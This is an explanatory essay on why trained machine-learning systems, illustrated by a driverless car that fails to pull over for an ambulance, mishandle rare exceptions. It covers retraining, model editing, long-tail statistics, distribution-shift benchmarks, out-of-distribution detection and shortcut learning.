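# Why machine-learning systems fail on rare exceptions, and why one corrective example rarely fixes them

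## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following step-by-step instructions written by a programmer. Such systems tend to do well in situations that are common in their training data and badly on rare exceptions. A rare exception is an infrequent situation that resembles common ones but in which the response that is right for them is wrong. People often add that telling a person once is usually enough to correct such a mistake, while a trained system needs a set of new examples and another round of training.

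An invented scene contains both halves of the claim. A car has learned to drive from recordings of human drivers, and one thing it has learned is to drive on at a green light. Today the light is green, an ambulance is coming up behind with its siren on, and the car drives on, in the ambulance's way. "You should have pulled over," says the passenger. (Real driverless cars have a mixed record here: Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017) shows one waiting at a green light while an ambulance crossed, and the US road-safety regulator NHTSA has since reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.)

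If a learner driver had been at the wheel, she would very probably pull over at the next siren. She would do the same for a fire engine, and she would not start pulling over at every green light. Psychologists study this ability as instruction-based learning. Baumann and Ruge (2025), in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, describe the ability to learn a new rule by instruction and apply it at the first attempt as an essential human skill. *Instructing somebody else to act* gives the example of a learner driver who turns an instructor's spoken words into a safe manoeuvre within seconds.

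The comparison slightly overstates how much the learner gets from one sentence, because she has spent years near roads and already knows what ambulances are for. Hearing a new rule is also not enough to act on it, according to the accounts that Baumann and Ruge describe, because a person first holds the rule in words and must then convert it into a form that guides action.

In the usual design, saying the same sentence to the trained network doesn't change its internal numbers, so it would compute the same answer if the scene came up again. The remark may not even reach the part of the system that drives. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes a voice assistant that lets riders request a pullover but otherwise has no control over the car's movement or route. A passenger cannot use it to teach the car about ambulances.

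### How a network comes by its behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models have billions of them. The invented car's network takes in camera images and sound and outputs a score for each possible action (drive on, wait, pull over). The weights determine which scores it outputs for each scene.

To set the weights, developers collect examples, each of which pairs a scene with what a good driver did in it. They also choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output for one example lies from the right answer. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, write the quantity that training then tries to make small as

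$$L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(Z_i, \theta),$$

where θ stands for all the weights together, the Z's are the n training examples, and ℓ is the loss on one of them. It is a plain average. The training program works out in which direction to shift each weight so that the average falls, shifts all of them slightly, and repeats this a great many times. Each shift is a weight update. If one scene in ten thousand has an ambulance in it, that scene counts for one ten-thousandth of the average, however much hangs on it.

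György and colleagues explain why neglecting rare examples can be reasonable. Examples too rare to appear in training are also unlikely to appear in the test, so missing them barely affects measured performance. This reasoning holds as long as the goal is good average performance and the system is used on the same mix of cases it was trained on.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, and that if one does not suit its surroundings, human experts have to rebuild it with new data. The mathematics doesn't require the freeze, and a developer could let the weights keep changing in use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating models after release, gives one reason not to. The benchmark report, safety review, integration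 tests and any outside sign-off all refer to one exact set of weights, so if the weights change, those documents describe a different model. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, add the cost of the training machinery and the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material.

### Four routes of correction

The most common remedy is **retraining**: further training on a set of examples, usually old and new together, followed by testing and a new release. Motional, a driverless-car developer, says that after a poor detection its engineers search the company's archive of drives for similar scenes and send them to human annotators for labelling. When they have enough samples, they retrain the models and check the result in simulation. In this process, one clip of the ambulance would only start the search for similar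 scenes. György and colleagues describe the same loop for language models, where a bad result on a new benchmark leads developers to add data and train again.

**Model editing** aims to avoid collecting more examples. It makes a targeted change to the weights, meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. In *Editable Neural Networks* (2020), Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues point out that in most networks every prediction depends on all the weights, so a change made for one input can spoil the answers to others. They require an edit to produce the wanted answer reliably, disturb other answers as little as possible, and take little computation. They took an ordinary image classifier with a 6.3% error rate and made a thousand separate edits, each forcing a new label onto a single picture. Plain gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, succeeded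 in 98.8% of cases and needed between three and four steps on average. But each edit changed the error rate on the whole test set by an average of 3.8 percentage points, a large side effect for relabelling one picture. A better-chosen update rule, confined to one part of the network, reduced this to 1.77 points. For a system that needs many corrections over its life, *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) adds the requirement that a new edit should not undo earlier ones.

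**In-context instruction** means putting text or examples into the model's input without changing its weights. Language models respond well to this, but according to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, what a model picks up this way disappears before the next conversation. Driving models that accept instructions in words also exist, at least in research. *Drive My Way* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) describes one that takes spoken-style instructions as short-term guidance on top of a longer-term profile of the driver. An instruction can outlast the trip if another component stores the text and puts it back into the input when a similar situation arises.

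Finally, a programmer can add a **hand-written rule** outside the network, such as "if an emergency vehicle is approaching with its siren on, pull over". Some developers have relied heavily on rules. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that NuTonomy ranked its rules from "don't hit pedestrians" at the top to a comfortable ride at the bottom, and did not use machine learning to decide what the car ought to do. But a rule about ambulances needs an ambulance detector, which is generally a trained network. Aurora, another developer, describes training its system on labelled camera data to recognise flashing lights, and designing the response as a further step. If the detector misses the ambulance, the car won't apply the rule. The crudest rule, a table of problem inputs and their right answers, needs no such detector, but Sinitsin and colleagues note that it fails as soon as the same object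 appears from another angle.

### The argument, step by step

The case for saying that rare exceptions call for retraining has five premises.

1. Rare exceptions are individually rare but jointly common.
2. Training for average accuracy neglects them.
3. One example does not fix the scope of the correction, that is, the set of future cases in which the corrected behaviour should apply.
4. One weight update changes too little or too much.
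5. In-context instruction does not last, or is not reliable.

Conclusion: correcting a system's behaviour on a rare exception normally takes retraining.

Premise 1 is about the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of all cases. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* applies the idea to driverless cars. Each kind of event is unlikely, so it is probably missing from the training data, but there are so many kinds that the total risk can't be ignored. To use invented numbers, if there are a thousand kinds of odd event and each occurs on one trip in a hundred thousand, about one trip in a hundred contains an odd event. Without this premise, a developer could dismiss the ambulance as a freak event, or patch a few known exceptions and stop.

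The third premise is the least obvious and probably the most important. If the clip of the ambulance is labelled "pull over", the pair fits the rule "pull over for sirens", but it also fits "pull over for large white vehicles" and "pull over at this junction". Nothing in the pair shows which rule is right. The learner driver has the same problem and uses what she already knows to solve it, so the premise, if true, applies to people too. Whether a network can solve it depends on what it retains from earlier training.

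A correction can also point out what makes the new case different. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) studies a learner that justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example. When the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right answer and a feature that distinguishes the new case from the earlier one. The paper proves limits on the number of mistakes such a learner can make. These limits depend on the complexity of the idea being learned and the number of exceptions, but not on the number of features the learner might have to consider. The passenger in the scene would have given this kind of feedback by saying "you should have pulled over, there was a siren," but didn't mention the siren.

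The argument has a gap. Premise 4 counts against model editing and premise 5 against in-context instruction, but neither counts against hand-written rules. A rule lasts, it does not change the model's weights, and the programmer who writes it decides its scope. The conclusion therefore also requires the assumption that programmers cannot write a good rule for every kind of case in the long tail. Premise 1 makes that plausible, but programmers may well be able to write a good rule for a single well-known exception such as an ambulance.

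### Two readings, and what would refute them

People confuse the claim that one example cannot correct a trained system with the very different claim that, in present practice, one example usually does not.

On the strong "cannot" reading, the obstacle lies in the technology itself. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) came close to this view. It uses the invented word "schmister", defined as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, to show that a person can use a new word as soon as they hear its definition, whereas deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". That judgement was about the systems of 2018. People now routinely instruct language models in context, so the strong reading can no longer rely on the lack of any such mechanism.

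One good counterexample refutes a universal claim, so what would count as one should be defined in advance. Somebody gives a system in use one example or one statement. Without retraining, the system then handles the original case correctly, handles new cases within the scope correctly (a fire engine, an ambulance at night), still behaves normally at ordinary green lights, and does all this on later trips as well. The test applies to the whole system, including its memory and rules, because its behavior affects the ambulance crew in the same way whether or not the weights changed.

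Tablan and colleagues come fairly close. They froze a language model's weights and gave it an external memory. After each failed attempt at a banking customer-service task, the model received the correct sequence of actions and wrote one rule of the form "when this, then that", which it could look up later. Over four rounds of the same tasks, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the same model without the memory, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the model without the memory never solved. Individual corrections had a lasting effect, but each was a complete worked solution, much richer than a passenger's remark, and a task that failed repeatedly could receive more than one. The model also met the same tasks again, so the result provides little evidence about scope.

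Two other methods change a model's weights, but neither meets the test above. The MIT EECS article describes SEAL, in which a language model rewrites a passage into several sets of study notes, tests which set helps most, and updates its weights on that set. One input does produce a lasting change, but performance on earlier tasks slowly declines as updates accumulate. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights inspect and edit itself without training. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. This is evidence against the idea that only another training run can permanently improve a released model. It does not meet the test because the model worked from many graded answers and trial runs, and smaller models in the same family either made no edit or broke themselves.

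The weak reading is about what usually happens, so no laboratory demonstration could refute it. Refuting it would take developers' release notes and incident files showing that engineers regularly fix rare exceptions in released systems with a single example or statement, and that the fixes last. Motional's account of its work supports the weak reading. Still, a habit of retraining is poor evidence for the strong reading, because developers who could safely fix an exception with one example might retrain anyway to keep their tests and sign-offs valid.

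People in the field disagree about how long the weak reading will stay true. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack of continual learning (learning from new material over time while keeping earlier abilities) a "huge huge problem" that nobody will solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with him. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has been more hopeful in public.

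## Rare exceptions and how they differ from unfamiliar inputs

The case for retraining starts from the premise that rare exceptions are individually rare but jointly common. Whether that is true depends on how quickly frequencies fall from the most common kinds of situation to the rarest. Under a Zipf distribution they fall slowly: the second most common kind turns up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and the i-th has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With K kinds in all, the share of cases belonging to kind i is

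$$p_i = \frac{1/i}{1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/K}.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of traffic situation (an invented number). The sum in the denominator is then about 9.79, so the most common kind makes up about 10% of cases and the 1,000th about one case in 9,800. The 9,000 rarer kinds together make up 23.5% of cases. If frequencies fell as 1/i² instead, those 9,000 kinds would make up about 0.05%, and a developer could nearly ignore them. The premise is therefore an empirical claim about how quickly frequencies fall, and it could hold for city driving but not for a warehouse.

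*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys research that applies this idea to training data. Its formal definition of long-tailed data comes from the theorist Vitaly Feldman, who also used it to prove a theorem about why accurate learners memorize rare examples. The definition divides each class of data into subpopulations, or groups of similar cases, such as scenes with an ambulance behind the car. The data are long-tailed if the sizes of these groups roughly follow a Zipf distribution. The groups need not match categories that people have names for.

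Developers can't list the kinds of situation they have never met, but they can estimate how often the next case will be of such a kind. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park while working on the Enigma ciphers. If N is the number of cases seen so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next case is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

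Only a case with no others of its kind in the log would have been new if it had arrived last. N₁ of the N logged cases fit that description, so the estimated chance that the next case will be of a new kind is N₁/N. If a fleet has logged 1,000,000 cases and 2,000 kinds appear once each, that chance is 0.2%, or one case in 500.

By the same reasoning, the share of future cases whose kind appears exactly once in the log is twice the number of kinds that appear twice, divided by N. If 800 kinds appear twice, that share is 0.16%. The fleet in this example will meet kinds it has logged once almost as often as kinds it has never logged.

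The estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the logged ones, so it fails when the fleet moves to a new city. It also depends on how finely someone sorts the cases, because finer sorting produces more kinds seen only once. Some new kinds of case are not exceptions. For example, a car should treat the first purple bus it encounters like any other bus.

### Five things that people run together

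The network has seen some examples of a rare case during training. For instance, a few dozen recordings might show an ambulance coming up from behind. These examples contribute very little to the average error that training minimizes, but engineers can find them, copy them or give them more weight.

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that never or almost never appeared in the training data. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two types. In semantic shift, the right labels never occurred in training, as when an animal classifier is shown a new species. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right label for any given input stays the same, as when a known species appears in fog.

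Sometimes only the frequencies change. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, write the training data as a mixture of domains (hospitals, regions, groups of users), each with its own distribution P_d and its own share q_d:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

In a subpopulation shift, every domain in the test also occurs in training, but in a different proportion. If the hypothetical car moves from a quiet suburb to a street beside a hospital, ambulances look the same, but the car meets many more of them. A fault in how it handles ambulances, which hardly affected its average performance in the suburb, now matters every day.

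A mislabelled example is an error in the data. Suppose a human driver didn't hear the siren and drove on, and the recording went into the training set as good driving. Next to thousands of ordinary green lights, this clip and a correct clip of a driver pulling over can both look unusual. Li and colleagues compare a photograph of a lobster half lost in background clutter with a photograph of a crab labelled "lobster". The cluttered lobster calls for better features or more pictures like it, while the crab needs to be relabelled or removed. They warn that engineers who confuse the two may filter out rare but valid examples as noise. In the driving case, such a filter could remove the only clips that show the right behaviour. They describe a check that involves training several models separately, since their predictions tend to agree more on valid rare examples than on outliers.

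Finally, two rules can conflict. A green light permits a car to go, but the car must give way to an emergency vehicle. The system may have learned both rules well but not which one takes priority. Either more recordings or a ranked list of rules, such as NuTonomy's, can supply that order.

One situation can fit several of these descriptions. An ambulance approaching from behind at a green light is a rare case and a conflict of rules, though it's clear which rule takes priority. If the developer has a large archive of recorded drives, it's probably not an out-of-distribution input.

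An ambulance parked at the kerb with its lights on looks much like an approaching one to a camera, but the right response is usually to slow down and pass with plenty of room. The parked ambulance is an exception to the rule a car would learn from the approaching one. If a developer corrects a car's failure to pull over by training it on a few clips labelled "pull over for flashing lights", the car may well stop behind every parked ambulance and wait.

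Traffic lights that have gone dark in a power cut can be either rare exceptions or unfamiliar inputs, depending on where the data came from. They may be absent from recordings made where the power seldom fails. In places with frequent cuts, they are a known subpopulation, and many traffic codes tell drivers to treat the junction as an all-way stop. A power cut can also darken every junction in a district at once, so an estimate based on ordinary weeks would badly understate how often the car will meet a dark junction that evening.

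When an officer waves cars through a red light, every part of the scene is ordinary: a red light, a person in the road, a bright jacket, a moving arm. The scene is difficult because the officer's signal overrides the light, while a pedestrian's wave does not. A test for strange-looking inputs could easily fail to flag it.

### What tests on shifted data found

Setting one domain's training share to zero in the mixture formula turns a rare case into an unseen one. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp, since a domain may be present in training "but at a very low frequency", and many rare exceptions probably fit that description. Research on out-of-distribution robustness, meaning how well a model keeps its accuracy when the data change, is therefore relevant to rare exceptions.

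WILDS was an attempt to measure the effect with shifts that arise in real use, because most earlier tests relied on artificial changes such as recoloured digits. It comprises ten datasets. Its authors trained standard models to minimize average loss and compared their scores with and without the shift. Six of the results were:

| Task | Shifted test | Score without shift | Score with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
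| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photos | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst-scoring demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Naming land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | New users, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Completing program code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

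The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the animal scores, which use macro F1, a measure that gives every species equal weight, however rare.

Harder test data did not fully explain the lower scores on shifted data. Where Koh and colleagues had enough data, they trained a second model on a mixture that included the test domains, and it scored much better than the first on the same kind of test data.

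They then tried three training methods designed to make models withstand shifts. Two penalize a model for treating the domains differently, and the third, Group DRO, concentrates training on whichever domain has the highest loss. On nine datasets, the methods generally failed to beat ordinary training. The exception was toxic comments, the only dataset with a pure subpopulation shift. Group DRO raised the worst group's score there from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the 92.2% average. This improvement fits the distinction between rare and unfamiliar cases, because developers can give more weight to a group that is in the data and labelled as a group, but not to one that is missing. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes a related benchmark, DomainBed, which tested 14 such methods under one protocol and showed that most previously reported gains came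 from inconsistent testing.

A handful of rare examples may also be too few to show whether a remedy worked. In all but one dataset in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the validation data (examples held back to choose between versions of a model) contained only two examples of each minority group. Scores on these data considerably overestimated performance on the final test. When developers try many settings, some version will get both examples right by chance, and they will pick it. An engineer with only two clips of ambulances would run the same risk.

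WILDS does not show how often shifts cause trouble, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large performance drops. They list object recognition for driving across different locations among the shifts that caused no drop. They also rejected a dataset of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. Predictions were worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not help. The more likely cause was noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing, so poor performance on a group does not prove that the group was too rare in training.

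In the satellite images, the gap between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years. Similarly, a car might handle an exception well in a familiar city but mishandle it in a new one, and testing the exception and the new city separately would miss the problem.

### Does better average accuracy carry over?

If accuracy on unfamiliar data rose predictably with accuracy on familiar data, developers could address much of the problem by raising average accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested for this relationship in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They scored each model on data similar to its training data and on data that differed from it, then plotted one score against the other on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

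For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Between the image dataset CIFAR-10 and a close reproduction of it, R² across 1,060 models was 0.997 (1 is a perfect fit). For the satellite images from WILDS, it was 0.984. The line usually ran below the line of equal accuracy, so models lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

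The pattern clearly failed on the tumour slides. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. When the noise's statistical structure matched that of the pictures, R² was 0.93.

Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of why a line might appear. There are two classes, and the inputs of each form a round cloud of width σ in a space of d dimensions, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier with weights θ draws a flat boundary between them. The shift changes the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the width from σ to γσ. Working out the accuracy before and after gives

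$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the stretching of the scale mentioned above. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so the last term almost vanishes (it shrinks like 1/√d). What remains is a straight line with slope α/γ.

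The proof works only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down badly when an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. Rare exceptions are close to that case. They are by definition situations in which the usual response is wrong, so a test made up of exceptions shifts the data in the direction where a model that has learned the usual response will fail, even if no adversary chose it. The straight line is good evidence that better models cope better with a new camera or a new year's satellite images, but much weaker evidence that they will handle exceptions such as stopping for the ambulance.

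*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data negative, so that models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse on shifted data.

### Large pretrained models

These benchmarks predate the practice of starting from a model pretrained on a vast collection of web images and text. It is hard to know which inputs are unfamiliar to such a model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the usual test domains are not well separated and no longer challenge large models enough, possibly because the pretraining data included the test images. A high score on an old robustness test may therefore show only that the model has already seen those images.

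Harder tests still reveal gaps in robustness. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a language model to propose realistic image defects for six fields. Models that match images with text varied substantially in how well they handled these defects.

Lin and colleagues looked for hard cases among ordinary objects. They took photographs from general collections and driving datasets and asked models whether each contained a given object, using one question whose correct answer was yes and one whose correct answer was no. A case counted as hard if CLIP and BLIP-2, two older models that match images with text, both failed to match the object to the photograph. Typically the object was at the edge of the scene or had an unusual form. GPT-4o answered 92% of questions correctly on ordinary cases and 65% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini fell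 from 91% to 64%. Several of the smaller models failed mostly by missing objects that were there, which is the dangerous kind of error for a car.

This result needs some discounting because the selection picked cases that similar models found difficult, which made a drop likely, and because the named models date from early 2025 or before. The cases are also "out-of-distribution" only in a loose sense, since people, cars and traffic signs are common on the web but appeared here in rare ways. By the distinctions drawn earlier, many of these are rare cases within familiar categories. They suggest that pretraining on enormous amounts of data had not removed the difficulty of such cases for models of that generation.

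Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard cases from 64% to 73% but reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary ones from 92% to 78%.

Further training on exceptions can help a model with exceptions of other kinds, but it can also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports an experiment in which two vision-language models were trained on cases with misleading cues, such as a background that suggests the wrong answer. The more types of misleading cue the training set contained, the better the models did on types they had not seen. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell.

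### Detecting the unfamiliar, and stopping

A system that could recognise odd cases might not need the right answer for every one. Out-of-distribution detection scores how strange each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. A simple version treats an input as strange when the network has low confidence in its best answer. Lin and colleagues describe how research has moved from detecting new categories towards failure detection, which aims to flag any input that the model is about to get wrong.

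Researchers usually report two numbers for a detector. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The second is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass without an alarm when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

Neither number reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. In the fleet from the Good-Turing example, 0.2% of cases are of a new kind. In a million cases, a hypothetical detector that passes 95% of familiar inputs and catches 80% of unfamiliar ones would catch 1,600 of the 2,000 new cases and raise 49,900 false alarms, about 31 for every new case caught. A stricter threshold for flagging inputs would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the new cases.

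The choice of test inputs also matters. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds its out-of-distribution pictures by blurring and pixelating photographs, adding noise, or repainting them in the style of Van Gogh. A detector could do well on these and still fail to flag the picture of the officer at the red light, because that picture is neither degraded nor odd. It could also miss the green light with the ambulance behind, since the network may be highly confident that it should drive on.

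Even a perfect detector would not determine what the car should do. It outputs one number, which could be equally high for a scene where the car should pull over, one where it should keep moving and one where it should ignore the purple bus. Somebody still has to supply the right response for each scene.

Defenders of detection can reply that a car doesn't need to know what a strange object is if it has a safe default, such as slowing down and stopping whenever it meets one. This is a good answer in many applications. A program that reads tissue slides can pass a doubtful one to a pathologist, with only a short delay for the patient. A delivery robot in a corridor can wait for somebody to come and look. The developer could then leave many rare cases unsolved at first and work through them slowly.

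On a road, though, stopping can be the wrong response. A car that stops in a single lane with an ambulance behind it blocks the ambulance, as driverless cars have done. When traffic lights are out, a car should stop, but it must then go when its turn comes. If an officer is waving traffic through a junction to clear it, a stopped car gets in the way. And with 31 false alarms for every real one, most of the stops would be in ordinary traffic.

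Developers can refine the default, for instance by making the car pull over to the kerb and call a remote operator. This would work much better for the approaching ambulance, if there is room at the kerb and the car starts moving over in time. It wouldn't help with the officer at the junction, and pulling over doesn't help if the ambulance is parked at the kerb. To choose between these defaults, the car has to recognise which kind of exception it faces.

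## Why training for average accuracy neglects exceptions

The second premise of the case for retraining is that training for average accuracy neglects rare exceptions. This can happen when handling an exception causes more errors elsewhere. Suppose an exception turns up once in 100,000 scenes and a car always gets it wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. Engineers then find a change to the network that handles the exception every time but also makes the car stop needlessly once in 50,000 scenes. The needless stops lower accuracy by 0.002 percentage points, twice what the change gains. Training that minimizes average error will therefore leave the change out.

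The calculation is correct, but it counts a needless stop and a blocked ambulance as one error each. If the developer counted a blocked ambulance as more than two errors, the change would be worth making.

The example also depends on the exception's side effect, which is that learning it causes errors on other cases. If a network could recognise the exception without getting other cases wrong, it would make slightly fewer errors on average, so minimizing average error would favour learning the exception. It is harder to explain why training often misses a small gain like this when nothing else would get worse.

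### The curse of rarity

To decide how to shift the weights, a training program computes a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. The program can't compute this over every scene a car might meet, so it estimates it from a sample of n scenes. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this estimate contains very little information about rare, safety-critical events. Write X for the gradient that one scene gives for one weight. The standard estimate is the average

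$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\mu_1) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{n}.$$

It is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off.

Liu and Feng divide all scenes into normal events A and critical events B. They assume that the gradients from normal events average out to zero, so that only critical events contribute to the true gradient μ. In that case, an estimate that replaces every normal scene's gradient with zero is also right on average:

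$$\hat\mu_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \,\mathbb{1}_B(i), \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\mu_2) = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{n},$$

where the last factor in the sum is 1 for a critical scene and 0 for a normal one. Let ρ be the share of scenes that are critical. If gradients are typically as large in normal scenes as in critical ones, the average of X² over critical scenes alone makes up a share ρ of the total, and

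$$\sigma_2^2 = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2 \;\le\; \rho\,(\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2) = \rho\,\sigma_1^2.$$

The main part of the paper's Theorem 1 implies that when one scene in a million is critical, the standard estimate has at least a million times the variance of the estimate that uses only critical scenes.

The effect on the amount of data needed is just as large. Suppose every critical scene gives the same gradient m, and gradients in normal scenes are about as large but equally likely to point in either direction. If a fraction ρ of scenes are critical, the true average gradient is ρm, and the noise in the standard estimate from n scenes is about m/√n. The noise shrinks to the size of the true average only when n reaches 1/ρ², which is a trillion scenes when ρ is one in a million. If the gradients from normal scenes were set to zero, a million scenes would be enough, and on average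 one of them would be critical.

The two assumptions behind this result are hard to satisfy at the same time. Liu and Feng defend the assumption about gradient size by pointing to the start of training, when the weights are random and gradients are large everywhere. But at that stage the gradients from normal scenes don't cancel out, because nearly all of them push the network towards basic driving. Late in training they roughly cancel, but in a network that fits normal scenes well they are also small, so they add little noise. If they were a thousandth the size of the gradients from critical scenes, the standard estimate would have only about twice the variance of the other estimate, not a million times.

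Both assumptions can hold when ordinary scenes stay noisy, for instance because human drivers respond differently to the same scene. They can also hold in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own trial actions and chance in a single trial can change the gradient greatly. The factor of a million therefore describes an unfavourable case, not training in general.

To use the better estimate, engineers must also know which scenes are critical. Liu and Feng warn that recordings of crashes aren't enough. Engineers also need recordings of near misses, and they should leave out the part of a crash recording before the danger arose. Tesla has proposed finding such events by comparing what the human driver did with what the driving software would have done. Engineers can also simulate rare events.

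### Slow learning without noise

Models can learn rare classes slowly even when the gradient has no sampling noise. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, removed that noise by computing each gradient from the whole training set, and their models still learned rare classes much more slowly than common ones.

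They explain the effect with a toy problem. Each class k has a single weight, whose right value is zero, and counts towards the average loss in proportion to its frequency π_k. After t steps of gradient descent with step size α, the weight is

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}.$$

The program uses one step size for all classes, and if it is too large, the updates for the most common class overshoot. If the most common class makes up 10% of cases and the step size is 10, that class reaches its correct value in one step. For a class that makes up one case in 100,000, each step covers 0.01% of the remaining distance, so getting halfway takes about 6,900 steps. For a simple classifier trained in very small steps, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on a class falls roughly as 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the class's share of cases and t is training time. A class a thousand times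 rarer therefore takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss.

In one experiment, researchers started with a set of handwritten digits that had about 5,000 images per digit. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying existing images and putting a barcode in a corner. These rare classes together made up half the data, but gradient descent made almost no progress on them.

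Adam, a training method widely used for language models, made progress on both halves. It divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a small but steady gradient can move a weight about as fast as a large one. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small language model, Adam likewise reduced the loss on rare words, while ordinary gradient descent made little or no progress on them. Counting rare classes more heavily in the loss also helped ordinary gradient descent.

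Adam is thus already a good remedy for part of the problem, but it may do less for the ambulance. It rescales the update to each weight separately, which helps most when a rare class has weights of its own, as in the toy problem. A scene with a green light and an ambulance probably shares most of its weights with ordinary green-light scenes, so the ordinary scenes would largely determine the scale of the updates. Kunstner and colleagues mainly studied how well the models fitted their training data, and a good fit there doesn't guarantee good results on new data.

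### Shortcuts that usually work

A network can fit every rare example in its training data and still fail on new ones. One reason is shortcut learning, in which the network relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. They trained a standard image network to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and it classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. On new pictures it scored 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

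They found the same pattern in two other tasks. A network that identified hair colour in celebrity photographs scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. A language model that judged whether one sentence contradicted another or followed from it scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. In its training data, words such as "never" were a good clue to a contradiction, though a sentence containing "never" can also follow from another.

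For the car, the green light could have the same role as the water. A network might learn to drive on at every green light and memorise its few ambulance clips as separate exceptions, recognising each by some detail specific to that recording. It would make no errors on the training data but would still drive on when the next ambulance came.

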